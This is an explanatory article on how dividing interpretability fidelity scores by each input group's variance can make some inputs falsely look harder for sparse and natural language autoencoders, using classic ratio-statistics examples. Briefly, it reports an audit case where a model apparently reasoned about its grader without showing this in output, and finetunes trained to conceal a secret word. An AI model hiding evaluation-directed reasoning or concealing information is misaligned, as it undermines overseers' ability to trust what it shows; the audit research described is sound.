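# How Normalization Can Make Inputs Look Harder in Interpretability Fidelity Metrics

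## Fidelity scores and their denominators

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its inner workings. Its tools are nearly always approximations that replace part of the model with something simpler or more readable, losing some information. A fidelity score measures how closely a tool reproduces the model's activations or behavior.

Most fidelity scores are ratios. The numerator comes from the tool's error, or from how much the tool gets right, and the denominator is a reference quantity for judging whether an error of that size is large or small. If the reference differs between two sets of inputs, the score can differ even when the tool makes the same error on both. The inputs with the smaller reference then look harder for the tool.

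### Activations and the tools that reproduce them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list, of often several thousand numbers. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. Activations therefore contain whatever the model has extracted from the text so far, but people can't read them directly.

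A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a small number of parts. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and sets negative results to zero. The resulting numbers, called latents, form a much longer list than the activation, and most of them are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per active latent, weighted by that latent's value. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the standard training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Whatever the decoder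 fails to rebuild is the SAE's error, which a researcher can't see by looking only at the latents.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use plain English where an SAE uses latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and the activation reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original activation. This objective doesn't require the description to be true, and the descriptions do contain false statements about the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify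 an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are components such as single attention heads, and the edges represent the flow of information between them. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that it performs most of the model's computation for one task. In a much-studied example, the model reads that Mary and John go to a store and that John gives an apple to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". To test the claim, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's normal output remains. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often change the scores significantly.

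### The scores

Suppose a tool rebuilds $n$ activations. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th activation, $\hat{x}_i$ for the tool's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{x}$ for the average of all $n$ activations. The mean squared error (MSE) is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 .$$

The double bars with the square mean: take the difference in each coordinate, square it, and add up the results. The variance of the activations has the same form, with the average in place of the reconstruction:

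$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

Dividing the error by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and subtracting that from one gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}}, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

(Some authors also divide squared errors by the number of coordinates. This cancels as long as they do it both above and below the line.)

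The variance is also the error of a system that, as Šekrst and Geld describe it, ignores its input and always returns the mean. An FVE of 0 means that the tool does no better than this system, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score falls below 0 if the tool does worse than the mean. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage in which they learned from written summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

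Normalized MSE makes the competitor explicit:

$$\text{normalized MSE} = \frac{\text{MSE of the tool}}{\text{MSE of a simple baseline}} .$$

Gao and colleagues use a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. If that mean is taken over the same activations, normalized MSE equals FVU.

Scores that measure the model's behavior also have denominators. Loss recovered, a common score for SAEs, is based on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Setting an activation to zero raises the loss, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction normally raises it less. Loss recovered divides the increase that the reconstruction avoids by the full increase from zeroing. Circuit faithfulness divides the change in output that the circuit produces by the change that the whole model produces, measuring both from a model with every component disabled.

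### Why researchers normalize

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and its reconstruction is (3, 2), the squared error is 4. Multiplying both by 10 gives (30, 40) and (30, 20), which raises the squared error to 400 although the relative error is the same. The same scaling also multiplies the variance of a set of activations by 100, so FVU does not change.

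Real activations can differ in scale by much more than that. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) write that activation magnitude "varies drastically across different models and intermediate layers", and illustrate this with one layer whose activations stay within about 1 and another where they reach about 100. For the same relative error, activations 100 times larger produce a squared error 10,000 times larger, so ranking layers by raw error would mostly rank them by activation size.

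Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025) give this reason for their choice of training loss in *FineScope*, a method for adapting a language model to one subject area. FineScope trains SAEs on the model's activations, uses them to pick relevant examples from a large collection of text, and then shrinks and retrains the model with those examples. Because the method may use SAEs at several layers, they replaced squared error with FVU to make reconstruction errors "comparable across layers and activation scales". They also expected the weights on the other loss terms to carry over better from layer to layer. The same concern arises outside language models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main score because the activations were centered but not rescaled, so the raw error depended on scale.

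Some researchers rescale the activations first and still normalize the error afterward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried the same NLAs on finetunes (versions of a model after further training). They also rescale every vector to a fixed length because, they write, activation norms "vary considerably across models, positions, and finetunes".

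Dividing by the variance works well for removing differences of scale between layers or models. Within one layer of one model, the units are already the same. But if a researcher sorts the inputs into groups and computes a new variance for each group, the denominators can still differ, because the activations in some groups are more spread out than in others.

### Equal errors, unequal scores

Suppose an interpretability tool makes the same mean squared error on two groups of inputs. Group A contains passages from all over the web. Group B contains customer-service messages that all follow one template, so their activations lie close together.

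| Group | Squared error | Variance | FVU | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (varied web text) | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B (templated messages) | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The tool's reconstructions are off by the same amount for web text and customer-service messages. Someone who sees only the last column will probably conclude that the tool works well on web text and badly on customer-service messages, because that column divides the two errors by different numbers. Dividing both errors by the same number, such as 100, would remove the gap.

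A difficulty gradient is a systematic change in a fidelity score across inputs, which people read as some inputs being harder for the tool. The drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is an artifactual difficulty gradient because it comes from the reference, not the tool's error.

The score of 0.50 for group B is correct. Always guessing the group's mean would give an error of only 20, and the tool removes just half of that. The score fairly describes how well the reconstructions preserve the differences among B's messages, but it does not mean that the reconstructions are further off on B than on A.

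The same arithmetic can also hide a real difference in error. A constructed group C, with a squared error of 40 and a variance of 400, has an FVE of 0.90. This is the same as A's, although C's squared error is four times as large.

Bringing every activation to length 1 does not prevent any of this. For vectors of length 1, the variance has a simple form:

$$\text{Var} = 1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

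If the vectors in a group point in many different directions, they largely cancel when averaged, so the mean is short and the variance is close to 1. The variance shrinks as the vectors align, because the mean gets longer. Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that the mean has length 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in another. The variances are then 0.75 and 0.19, so the same squared error of 0.1 gives an FVE of 0.87 in the first group and 0.47 in the second.

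Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared FVE across groups of inputs to test whether an NLA trained on one model still works on finetunes of that model, and whether it does worse on prompts related to the finetuning than on neutral ones. They used finetunes that conceal a secret word. With Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by an average of 0.309 on prompts about the secret word and 0.075 on neutral prompts, compared with the original model. The denominator cannot explain this gap, because the researchers divided every error by the same variance, computed from the original model's activations on neutral prompts. Error therefore rose about four times as much on the secret-word prompts. If they had divided each prompt set's error by its own variance, readers could not have compared the rises in error from the scores alone.

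### What a false gradient costs

NLAs already inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes them as common in pre-deployment audits and gives an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. NLAs helped researchers spot episodes in which the model seemed to be thinking about whoever would grade its work, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model's output showed no sign of this.

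An audit team might score its NLA separately on ordinary chats and on long coding sessions, and get 0.90 and 0.50 from equal errors. It might then discount what the NLA shows about the coding sessions, even though the reconstructions there are as close as on the chats. Or it might train the NLA on more coding sessions to raise the lower score, which could take a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main training stage for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Extra training might help, but the two scores are not evidence that errors are larger on coding sessions than on chats. And if some other kind of input resembles group C, the team will rely on the NLA where its errors are largest.

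A good reconstruction score does not guarantee informative descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested how well NLA descriptions reveal the historical period of a text, or the method a model uses on a math problem. The descriptions improved on both tests early in training and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Comparing scores between models is also unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. They caution that differences between the models make this hard to interpret. One such difference may be how much the activations vary, since a lower FVE can come from larger errors or from less variation, and FVE alone cannot distinguish the two.

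## What statistics teaches about ratios

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1897, when Karl Pearson showed that dividing two unrelated measurements by a third makes the resulting ratios correlate. He was thinking of anatomists, who compared skulls by indices such as breadth divided by length. A correlation between two such indices could come entirely from the shared length.

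### Pearson's spurious correlation

Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ can each be 9 or 11, and all eight combinations occur equally often. The three numbers are then independent, so every correlation between them is zero. If we divide $x$ and $y$ by $z$, both ratios average 1.11 when $z$ is 9 and 0.91 when $z$ is 11. The ratios tend to rise and fall together because they share $z$, and their correlation is 0.50.

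The general result depends on the coefficient of variation, which is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. Write $m_x$ for the mean of $x$ and $v_x$ for its coefficient of variation, and likewise for $y$ and $z$. If $x$ lies a fraction $\delta_x$ above its mean and $z$ a fraction $\delta_z$ above its own, then for small deviations

$$\frac{x}{z} \approx \frac{m_x}{m_z}\,(1 + \delta_x - \delta_z).$$

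In the same way, $y/z$ deviates by about $\delta_y - \delta_z$. Because $x$, $y$ and $z$ are uncorrelated, the two deviations have only $\delta_z$ in common, and its variance is $v_z^2$. Dividing this shared variance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2 + v_z^2)(v_y^2 + v_z^2)}} .$$

If all three coefficients of variation are equal, this comes to one half. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same formula and illustrates it with bone measurements. If someone measures three bones of the skeleton in many people, groups the measurements in threes at random, and divides two in each group by the third, the two ratios will still correlate, probably at close to 0.5, although the bones in each group come from different people.

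Real skulls come close to this. An exercise in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses Pearson's data, with coefficients of variation of 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length, even when the measurements are combined at random.

The same thing can happen when researchers compare two interpretability tools. Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that they score an SAE and an NLA on the same batches of text, and that the tools' squared errors are unrelated to each other and to the variance of the activations. Each error has a coefficient of variation of 10% across batches, and the variance has one of 20%. If the researchers divide each error by that batch's variance, the two FVUs will correlate at about 0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.8. This correlation comes from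 the shared denominator, so it isn't evidence that some batches are hard for any tool.

### When a ratio is free of its denominator

A single ratio can also correlate with its own denominator, which is how an artifactual difficulty gradient arises. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data*, written for obesity researchers, who routinely divide one bodily measurement by another. They made up ten pairs of numbers in which $Y$ and $X$ are uncorrelated, but the ratio $Y/X$ correlates with $X$ at −0.675. Researchers usually divide by $X$ to remove its influence, but here the division created one. If $Y$ is a tool's error and $X$ is the variance, then FVU falls as the variance rises, even though the tool's error is unrelated to the variance.

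To see when division does work, suppose that error follows a straight line in the variance $V$:

$$\text{error} = \alpha + \beta V .$$

Dividing both sides by $V$ gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{V} = \beta + \frac{\alpha}{V} .$$

The ratio still depends on $V$ unless the intercept $\alpha$ is zero. The intercept is the error the line predicts at zero variance. If it is positive, low-variance inputs get higher ratios and look harder, while a negative intercept makes high-variance inputs look harder.

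In a constructed example with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an input group with a variance of 100 has an error of 10 and an FVU of 0.10. A group with a variance of 20 has a lower error, 6, but its FVU is 0.30, three times as high.

Allison and colleagues report a proof that, for normally distributed pairs, the ratio is uncorrelated with its denominator if and only if the intercept is zero. Accountants encountered the same condition when they divided companies' figures by a measure of size. *Non proportionality in ratios* (1997) cites earlier work arguing that such division removes the effect of size only if the numerator is proportional to the denominator, which means their relationship is a straight line through the origin.

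In real data the estimated intercept is never exactly zero, so researchers need a way to decide when it is close enough. One suggested rule is to use the ratio unless the intercept differs significantly from zero. The ten pairs from Allison and colleagues show why this is risky. Their intercept is 2.19, as large as the average value of $Y$, but with so few points it is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.061). The rule would allow the ratio even though the ratio is significantly correlated with $X$ (p = 0.032).

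If the errors scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere, dividing by $V$ also makes the ratios scatter more where $V$ is small. At a variance of 20, they then spread five times as widely as at a variance of 100. A few extreme FVUs among low-variance inputs therefore don't necessarily mean that the tool behaves erratically on them.

The physiologist J. M. Tanner showed what a nonzero intercept can do to medical diagnosis. Doctors judged a patient's stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps in one beat, against a norm per kilogram of body weight. Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, plotted the two measurements for 50 healthy young men and fitted a line:

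$$\text{stroke volume (ml)} = 0.32 \times \text{weight (kg)} + 79.5 .$$

The intercept accounts for most of a typical man's stroke volume of 102 ml. A per-weight norm leaves out the intercept and uses a line from the origin through the average man, with a slope of 1.45 ml per kilogram. Tanner calculated that this norm is about 20% too high for a man of 90 kg. The table applies both norms to the lightest and the heaviest of the 50 men.

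| | Weight | Stroke volume | Per-weight norm | Norm from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest man | 48.2 kg | 85 ml | 70 ml | 95 ml |
| Heaviest man | 90.9 kg | 94 ml | 132 ml | 109 ml |

The lightest man's heart pumps 22% more than the per-weight norm, and the heaviest man's pumps 29% less. Both are somewhat low when compared with the fitted line, at 10% and 13% below it. A doctor using the ratio might have worried about the heavy man's heart mainly because he was heavy. In another paper of the same year, Tanner suggested that many patients doctors had labelled abnormal perhaps had "no more formidable a disease than statistical artefact".

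If a tool's error has a large intercept, dividing by the variance raises the scores of low-variance inputs, just as dividing by body weight raises the light man's. Here, though, a high score counts as a sign of difficulty.

### Storks and babies

That quotation comes by way of Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide mainly about confidence limits. Franz also covers the best-known example of a misleading ratio, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman invented in 1952. A researcher wants to know whether storks bring babies and counts both in several counties. Larger counties have more of everything, so the researcher divides both counts by the number of women. Franz gives a simplified version of the data:

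| | County 1 | County 2 | County 3 | County 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (tens of thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Babies | 15.8 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Storks | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Babies / women | 15.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Storks / women | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The birth rate and the stork rate have a correlation of 0.997. Even with four counties, this is highly significant.

Partial regression avoids the problem by leaving the counts undivided. The researcher first predicts babies from women alone:

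$$\text{babies} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{women} .$$

The best line has an intercept of about 10.9 and a slope of 4.8, and it misses no county by more than 0.3. The researcher then adds storks as a second predictor,

$$\text{babies} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{women} + \gamma \times \text{storks},$$

and checks whether the predictions get significantly better. They don't (p = 0.5), so there is no reason to think that storks matter once the number of women is known.

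The ratios are misleading because both intercepts are positive. Dividing the first equation by the number of women gives a birth rate of roughly $4.8 + 10.9/\text{women}$. The corresponding line for storks has an intercept of 2.1 and a slope of 1.1, so the stork rate is roughly $1.1 + 2.1/\text{women}$. Both rates are a constant plus a positive multiple of $1/\text{women}$, and little else affects them in these counties, so they are almost certain to correlate.

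Pearson's formula leads to the same diagnosis. Allison and colleagues give a longer version of it for measurements that do correlate with one another. If $x$ and $y$ are related only through the common denominator $z$, the numerator of that version factors into

$$(r_{xz}v_x - v_z)(r_{yz}v_y - v_z),$$

where $r_{xz}$ is the correlation between $x$ and $z$, and $r_{yz}$ the correlation between $y$ and $z$. The first factor is zero exactly when the line predicting $x$ from $z$ has an intercept of zero, and the second does the same for $y$. One zero intercept is therefore enough to remove the spurious correlation. If the number of babies had been proportional to the number of women, the birth rate would have been constant apart from noise, and the stork rate would have had nothing to correlate with.

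The intercept can be nonzero even though a county without women has no babies. Franz illustrates this with the fuel consumption of cars. A car that doesn't move uses no fuel, and over long distances fuel use rises in a straight line with distance. But cars use disproportionately more fuel on short trips, so the line through the long trips doesn't pass through the origin. Comparing the miles per gallon of a car used for short trips with those of a car used for long ones would therefore be unfair to the first.

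An interpretability researcher could raise the same objection, because if every activation in a set is identical, a tool that has learned that activation makes no error. But the groups a researcher compares all have some variance, often a good deal. The relevant intercept is that of a line fitted to those groups, and it can be found only from the data.

Partial regression also applies to fidelity scores. A researcher who suspects that a tool performs poorly on, for example, computer code can first predict error from variance and then check whether adding the share of code improves the prediction. Correlating FVU with the share of code would repeat the stork mistake if code also has low variance.

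### The error-variance slope

A straight line is only one way in which error might depend on variance. Measurements that range over several orders of magnitude often fit a power law better:

$$\text{error} = c\,V^{b}, \qquad \log \text{error} = \log c + b \log V .$$

On logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line with slope $b$, called the error-variance slope. If $b$ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in variance comes with a tenfold rise in error.

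The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. When the baseline predicts the mean, so that its error is $V$, the normalized MSE therefore follows

$$\log \text{normalized MSE} = \log \text{error} - \log V = \log c + (b - 1)\log V .$$

The line for normalized MSE has slope $b - 1$, where $b$ is the slope of the line for error. If a researcher fits both lines to the same inputs by least squares, this always holds, however widely the points scatter around the power law.

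Suppose one group of inputs has a tenth of the variance of another. The table compares the two groups on both scores.

| Slope $b$ | Raw error of the low-variance group | Its normalized MSE |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2 times as large | 32 times as large |
| 0 | the same | 10 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.32 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
| 1 | 0.1 times as large | the same |
| 1.5 | 0.03 times as large | 0.32 times as large |

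At $b = 0$ the tool's error doesn't depend on the variance, so the tenfold gap in normalized MSE is entirely an artifact of dividing by the variance. This happens in the earlier constructed example, where the error is 10 on both the templated messages and the varied web text. At $b = 1$ the error is the same fraction of the variance everywhere, so raw error is misleading because its tenfold gap comes only from scale.

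When $b$ is between 0 and 1, the two scores rank the groups in opposite orders: the high-variance group looks harder by raw error, and the low-variance group looks harder by normalized MSE. Which ranking is right depends on what "harder" means. When $b$ is below 0 or above 1, the scores agree on the order but not on the size of the gap. Knowing $b$ is therefore a good first step in finding out where a gradient comes from.

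The zero-intercept condition fits into this picture. For the straight line $\alpha + \beta V$, the slope on logarithmic scales at any given variance is

$$b = \frac{\beta V}{\alpha + \beta V} .$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, $b$ is 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the range where the scores disagree. For Tanner's line, $b$ is about 0.22 near the average man, so stroke volume rises with weight while stroke volume per kilogram falls.

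A fitted slope can also show that a ratio is justified. Franz describes a study of recreational runners in which Nevill and colleagues (1992) predicted 5-km running speed from maximum oxygen uptake and body mass. They fitted a power law and estimated both exponents from the data, getting 1.01 for oxygen uptake and −1.03 for body mass. This is almost exactly oxygen uptake divided by mass, so the simple ratio was justified. When the exponent isn't 1, a researcher can divide by the appropriate power instead. Body mass index, for example, divides weight by height squared.

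Logarithms also help when it isn't obvious which quantity should be the numerator. Coenders and Arimany Serrat (2026), in *Accounting statement analysis at industry level*, point out that correlating another variable with the ratio of two accounting figures can give conflicting results depending on whether the analyst uses $x_1/x_2$ or $x_2/x_1$. With log-ratios, swapping the two figures changes only the sign. They also find that logs tend to reduce outliers and uneven scatter. Allison and colleagues consider power laws useful but warn that the approach makes assumptions about how the errors are distributed and that the estimates need a correction for bias.

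### The case for and against ratio variables

In *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, Kronmal (1993) recommends that researchers stop using ratios in regression analysis. He showed that using a ratio as the outcome or a predictor in a regression can lead to incorrect or misleading conclusions. He noted that Pearson, Neyman and Tanner had all warned about this and that researchers had largely ignored them.

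Bollen and Ward had reached a narrower conclusion in *Ratio Variables in Aggregate Data Analysis* (1979). They separate three reasons for using a ratio: to measure something that is itself a ratio, to control for an outside factor, and to even out scatter that grows with the denominator. They think using a ratio to control for an outside factor works only under exceptional conditions.

The defense of ratios is almost as old as the modern criticism. In *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, Kuh and Meyer (1955) worked out when the correlation between two ratios with a common denominator equals the partial correlation between their numerators, with the denominator held constant. They also derived the conditions under which regression on ratios gives the best unbiased estimates, and found that these hold more often for cross-sectional data than for time series. Ratios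 are legitimate when the relevant conditions hold, so analysts who use them need to check those conditions.

The sociologists Firebaugh and Gibbs (1985) went further and argued that dividing by a confounding variable such as population size does not in itself introduce bias. *Using Ratio Variables to Control for Population Size*, also by Firebaugh and Gibbs, used simulations to compare this method with leaving the variables undivided and adding population as a separate predictor. It concluded that ratios had appeared inferior only because earlier comparisons typically left one term out of the ratio equation. With that term restored, the ratio method did better.

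The equations in Franz's guide show where a term can go missing. In the stork example, dividing every term of the full equation by the number of women gives

$$\frac{\text{babies}}{\text{women}} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{\text{women}} + \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\text{storks}}{\text{women}} .$$

This equation has the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as the one before division. If the scatter in babies grows in proportion to the number of women, this equation is also the better one to fit, because ordinary regression assumes even scatter and dividing by the number of women makes the scatter even. A researcher who simply correlates the two rates drops the first term, which amounts to assuming that $\alpha$ is zero. The researcher then attributes to the stork rate what $1/\text{women}$ would have explained.

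The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither side disputes the algebra, and a ratio with its extra term avoids the stork problem. Kronmal advises against a practice that easily goes wrong, while Firebaugh and Gibbs defend a version of it that requires some care.

However, their defense doesn't help much when fidelity scores are reported the usual way, as a table of FVE by input type. Such a table isn't a regression, so it has no place for an $\alpha/V$ term. It's fine as a measurement in its own right, but anyone who reads it as a comparison of the tool's errors, adjusted for variance, is assuming a zero intercept that probably nobody has checked.

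The ratio alone is ambiguous, even without any regression. A group's ratio can be higher because its error is larger or its variance is smaller. Allison and colleagues point out that it can also be higher because both components are higher, with the numerator up by a larger proportion, or because both are lower, with the denominator down by a larger proportion. They therefore suggest reporting the two components alongside the ratio. With each group's error and variance, a reader can tell these cases apart.

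### R-squared and narrow ranges

Many readers will have met the same problem as a quirk of R-squared, the usual measure of how well a regression fits. R-squared is the share of the variance in an outcome that the predictions account for, which makes it a fraction of variance explained. Suppose that an outcome $y$ depends on a predictor $x$ through a line with slope $\beta$, plus residual errors that are unrelated to $x$. Writing $\sigma_x^2$ for the variance of $x$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for that of the residuals, the variance of $y$ is $\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2$, and

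$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2} .$$

If a researcher keeps only cases from a narrow range of $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ falls. The residual variance stays the same but the total variance shrinks, so the ratio of residual to total variance rises and R-squared falls.

In a constructed example, rents rise by €10 per square meter and the residuals have a standard deviation of €100. Across a whole city, floor area has a standard deviation of 49 square meters, so it contributes about 240,000 to the variance of rents, while the residuals add 10,000. This gives an R-squared of 0.96. In a single block of similar apartments, floor area has a standard deviation of only 7.5 square meters and contributes 5,625, so R-squared is 0.36. The predictions are off by about €100 in both places, so they are equally useful to a tenant who wants to know what an apartment should cost.

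The residual error here doesn't change with the variance, so this is another case of $b = 0$. FVE behaves the same way, except that it can go negative. A regression with an intercept never has a negative R-squared on the data used to fit it, because predicting the mean is always one of the possible fits. But an interpretability tool trained on all kinds of text can do worse than predicting the mean when it is scored on only one kind. With a constant error of 10, its FVE is 0.90 at a variance of 100, 0 at a variance of 10, and −1 at a variance of 5.

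Sorting inputs into groups usually narrows the range within each group, because people tend to put similar inputs together. The total variance of a collection equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the groups' means, so whenever the means differ, the groups are less varied on average than the whole.

Suppose a collection consists of two equally large groups. Each has a variance of 20, and the distance between their means adds 80, so the total variance is 100. A tool with a squared error of 10 on each group gets an FVE of 0.90 on the whole collection, but it gets 0.50 on each group when scored against that group's own variance. Both groups look much harder to reconstruct than the whole collection, although the reconstructions are the same.

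## Deciding what "harder" means

The blog post *some observations about nla explanations* ran an NLA for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 random tokens and sorted those from chats by reconstruction error. Whitespace and punctuation were hard to reconstruct, while tokens containing full words were easy. The post's tentative explanation is that a model can be thinking about almost anything at a space, but is probably thinking about rhythm at "rhythmic". If so, activations vary more at spaces, and dividing each token type's error by its own variance could shrink the gap or even reverse it. Whether spaces still count as harder would then depend on whether "harder" means higher raw error or higher error relative to variance.

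### Four meanings of difficulty

The table shows a constructed example in which a tool reconstructs web text with a variance of 100 and templated messages with a variance of 20. By two of the four reasonable measures of difficulty, the web text is harder, and by the other two, the templated messages are.

| Measure | Web text | Templated messages | Harder group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in absolute units | 12 | 6 | Web text |
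| Error divided by the group's variance | 0.12 | 0.30 | Templated messages |
| Error beyond that of an equally limited method (8 and 6) | 4 | 0 | Web text |
| Rise in the model's loss | 0.02 | 0.05 | Templated messages |

Absolute error is the right measure of how far the reconstructions are from the activations. This distance matters to someone who feeds the reconstructions to a classifier trained on the original activations, because an error of a given size and direction shifts a linear classifier's output by the same amount no matter how much the activations in the group vary.

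Relative error better measures how well the tool preserves the differences within a group. The templated messages are so alike that an error of 6 hides more of the differences among them than an error of 12 does for the web text.

Comparing a tool's error with that of an equally limited method shows whether the tool does worse than it has to. Any SAE with 80 active latents, or any NLA with one paragraph of text, will make some error, and more on some inputs than on others. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of this difficulty is common to SAEs of different sizes. They could predict a token's error under a larger SAE well by multiplying its error under a small one by a constant, though less well the more the sizes differed. If every SAE does badly on a token, a large error on it isn't evidence of a flaw in one particular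 SAE.

The fourth measure is damage to the model's output when reconstructions replace the activations, which shows whether the error matters. The size of the error is only a rough guide to this damage. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities significantly more than random points equally far from the original activation. The gap generally narrowed when the random points lay in more realistic directions, but this varied by layer. However, Engels and colleagues split SAE error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activation and a part that can't, and found that each part raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

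Measures of damage can also disagree. The SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) had a normalized MSE of 0.24, against 0.13 for a standard SAE, and moved the model's output distribution more than four times as far from the original. But it made the model better at predicting the next token.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report a real case in which the meanings come apart. They trained an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-8B and sorted tokens into four equal groups by the length of their activations. FVE was 0.77 overall but −184 in the group with the longest activations. They point out that the variance within this group is small compared with the variance of all tokens, so the denominator explains part of the drop. But the absolute error is large too. Reconstructions in this group were 9.5 times as long as the activations, so they missed by at least 8.5 times the activation's length.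 (Errors this large in a quarter of the tokens are hard to square with an overall FVE of 0.77, so the figures may come from different samples or averages.)

Some of the error was also avoidable. An SAE with the same average number of active latents, but an encoder that mostly ignores length, had an FVE of 0.33 on the same group. However, the original SAE's reconstructions barely changed the model's output, scoring 0.984 over all tokens on a scale where 1 means no change. This is probably because the model rescales activations before most of its computations, which discards their length. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of two tokens' activations, without any SAE, the output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. The long activations are therefore hard by the first three measures but probably not by the fourth.

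### The case for relative error

The strongest argument for relative error comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a limited number of bits can represent a signal. For a Gaussian (normally distributed) source with variance $\sigma^2$ and a budget of $R$ bits per dimension, the smallest achievable squared error is

$$D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R} .$$

Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) explain this result and its extensions in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*. Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. Dividing the squared error by $\sigma^2$ leaves $2^{-2R}$, so the relative error depends only on the bit budget $R$.

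| Bits per dimension | Least error at variance 100 | Least error at variance 20 | FVU for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.016 |

The high-variance group looks five times as hard by absolute error in every row, although the code is optimal for both groups. The error-variance slope here is $b = 1$.

The relative error is also the same at every scale for non-Gaussian sources, because rescaling the inputs and the best code's reconstructions by the same factor leaves FVU unchanged and takes no extra bits. Kipnis and colleagues note that the error is also proportional to the input's variance for a practical method, rounding each number to one of a limited set of levels. With evenly spaced levels, efficient labels and many bits, this error is about 1.42 times the theoretical minimum for a Gaussian source.

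By contrast, keeping the absolute error constant takes more bits for more varied inputs. Someone who measures to the nearest centimeter makes similar errors on a pencil and on a wall, but has to write down more digits for the wall. According to the formula, each doubling of the standard deviation requires one more bit per dimension.

In the earlier example, a tool made an error of 10 both on web text with a variance of 100 and on messages with a variance of 20. An ideal Gaussian code would need 1.66 bits per dimension to match that error on the web text, but only 0.5 bits on the messages. If the tool has the same budget for both groups, it uses that budget much less effectively on the messages. The messages' lower score is an artifact if difficulty means absolute error, but it reflects a real shortfall if difficulty means falling short of what the budget allows.

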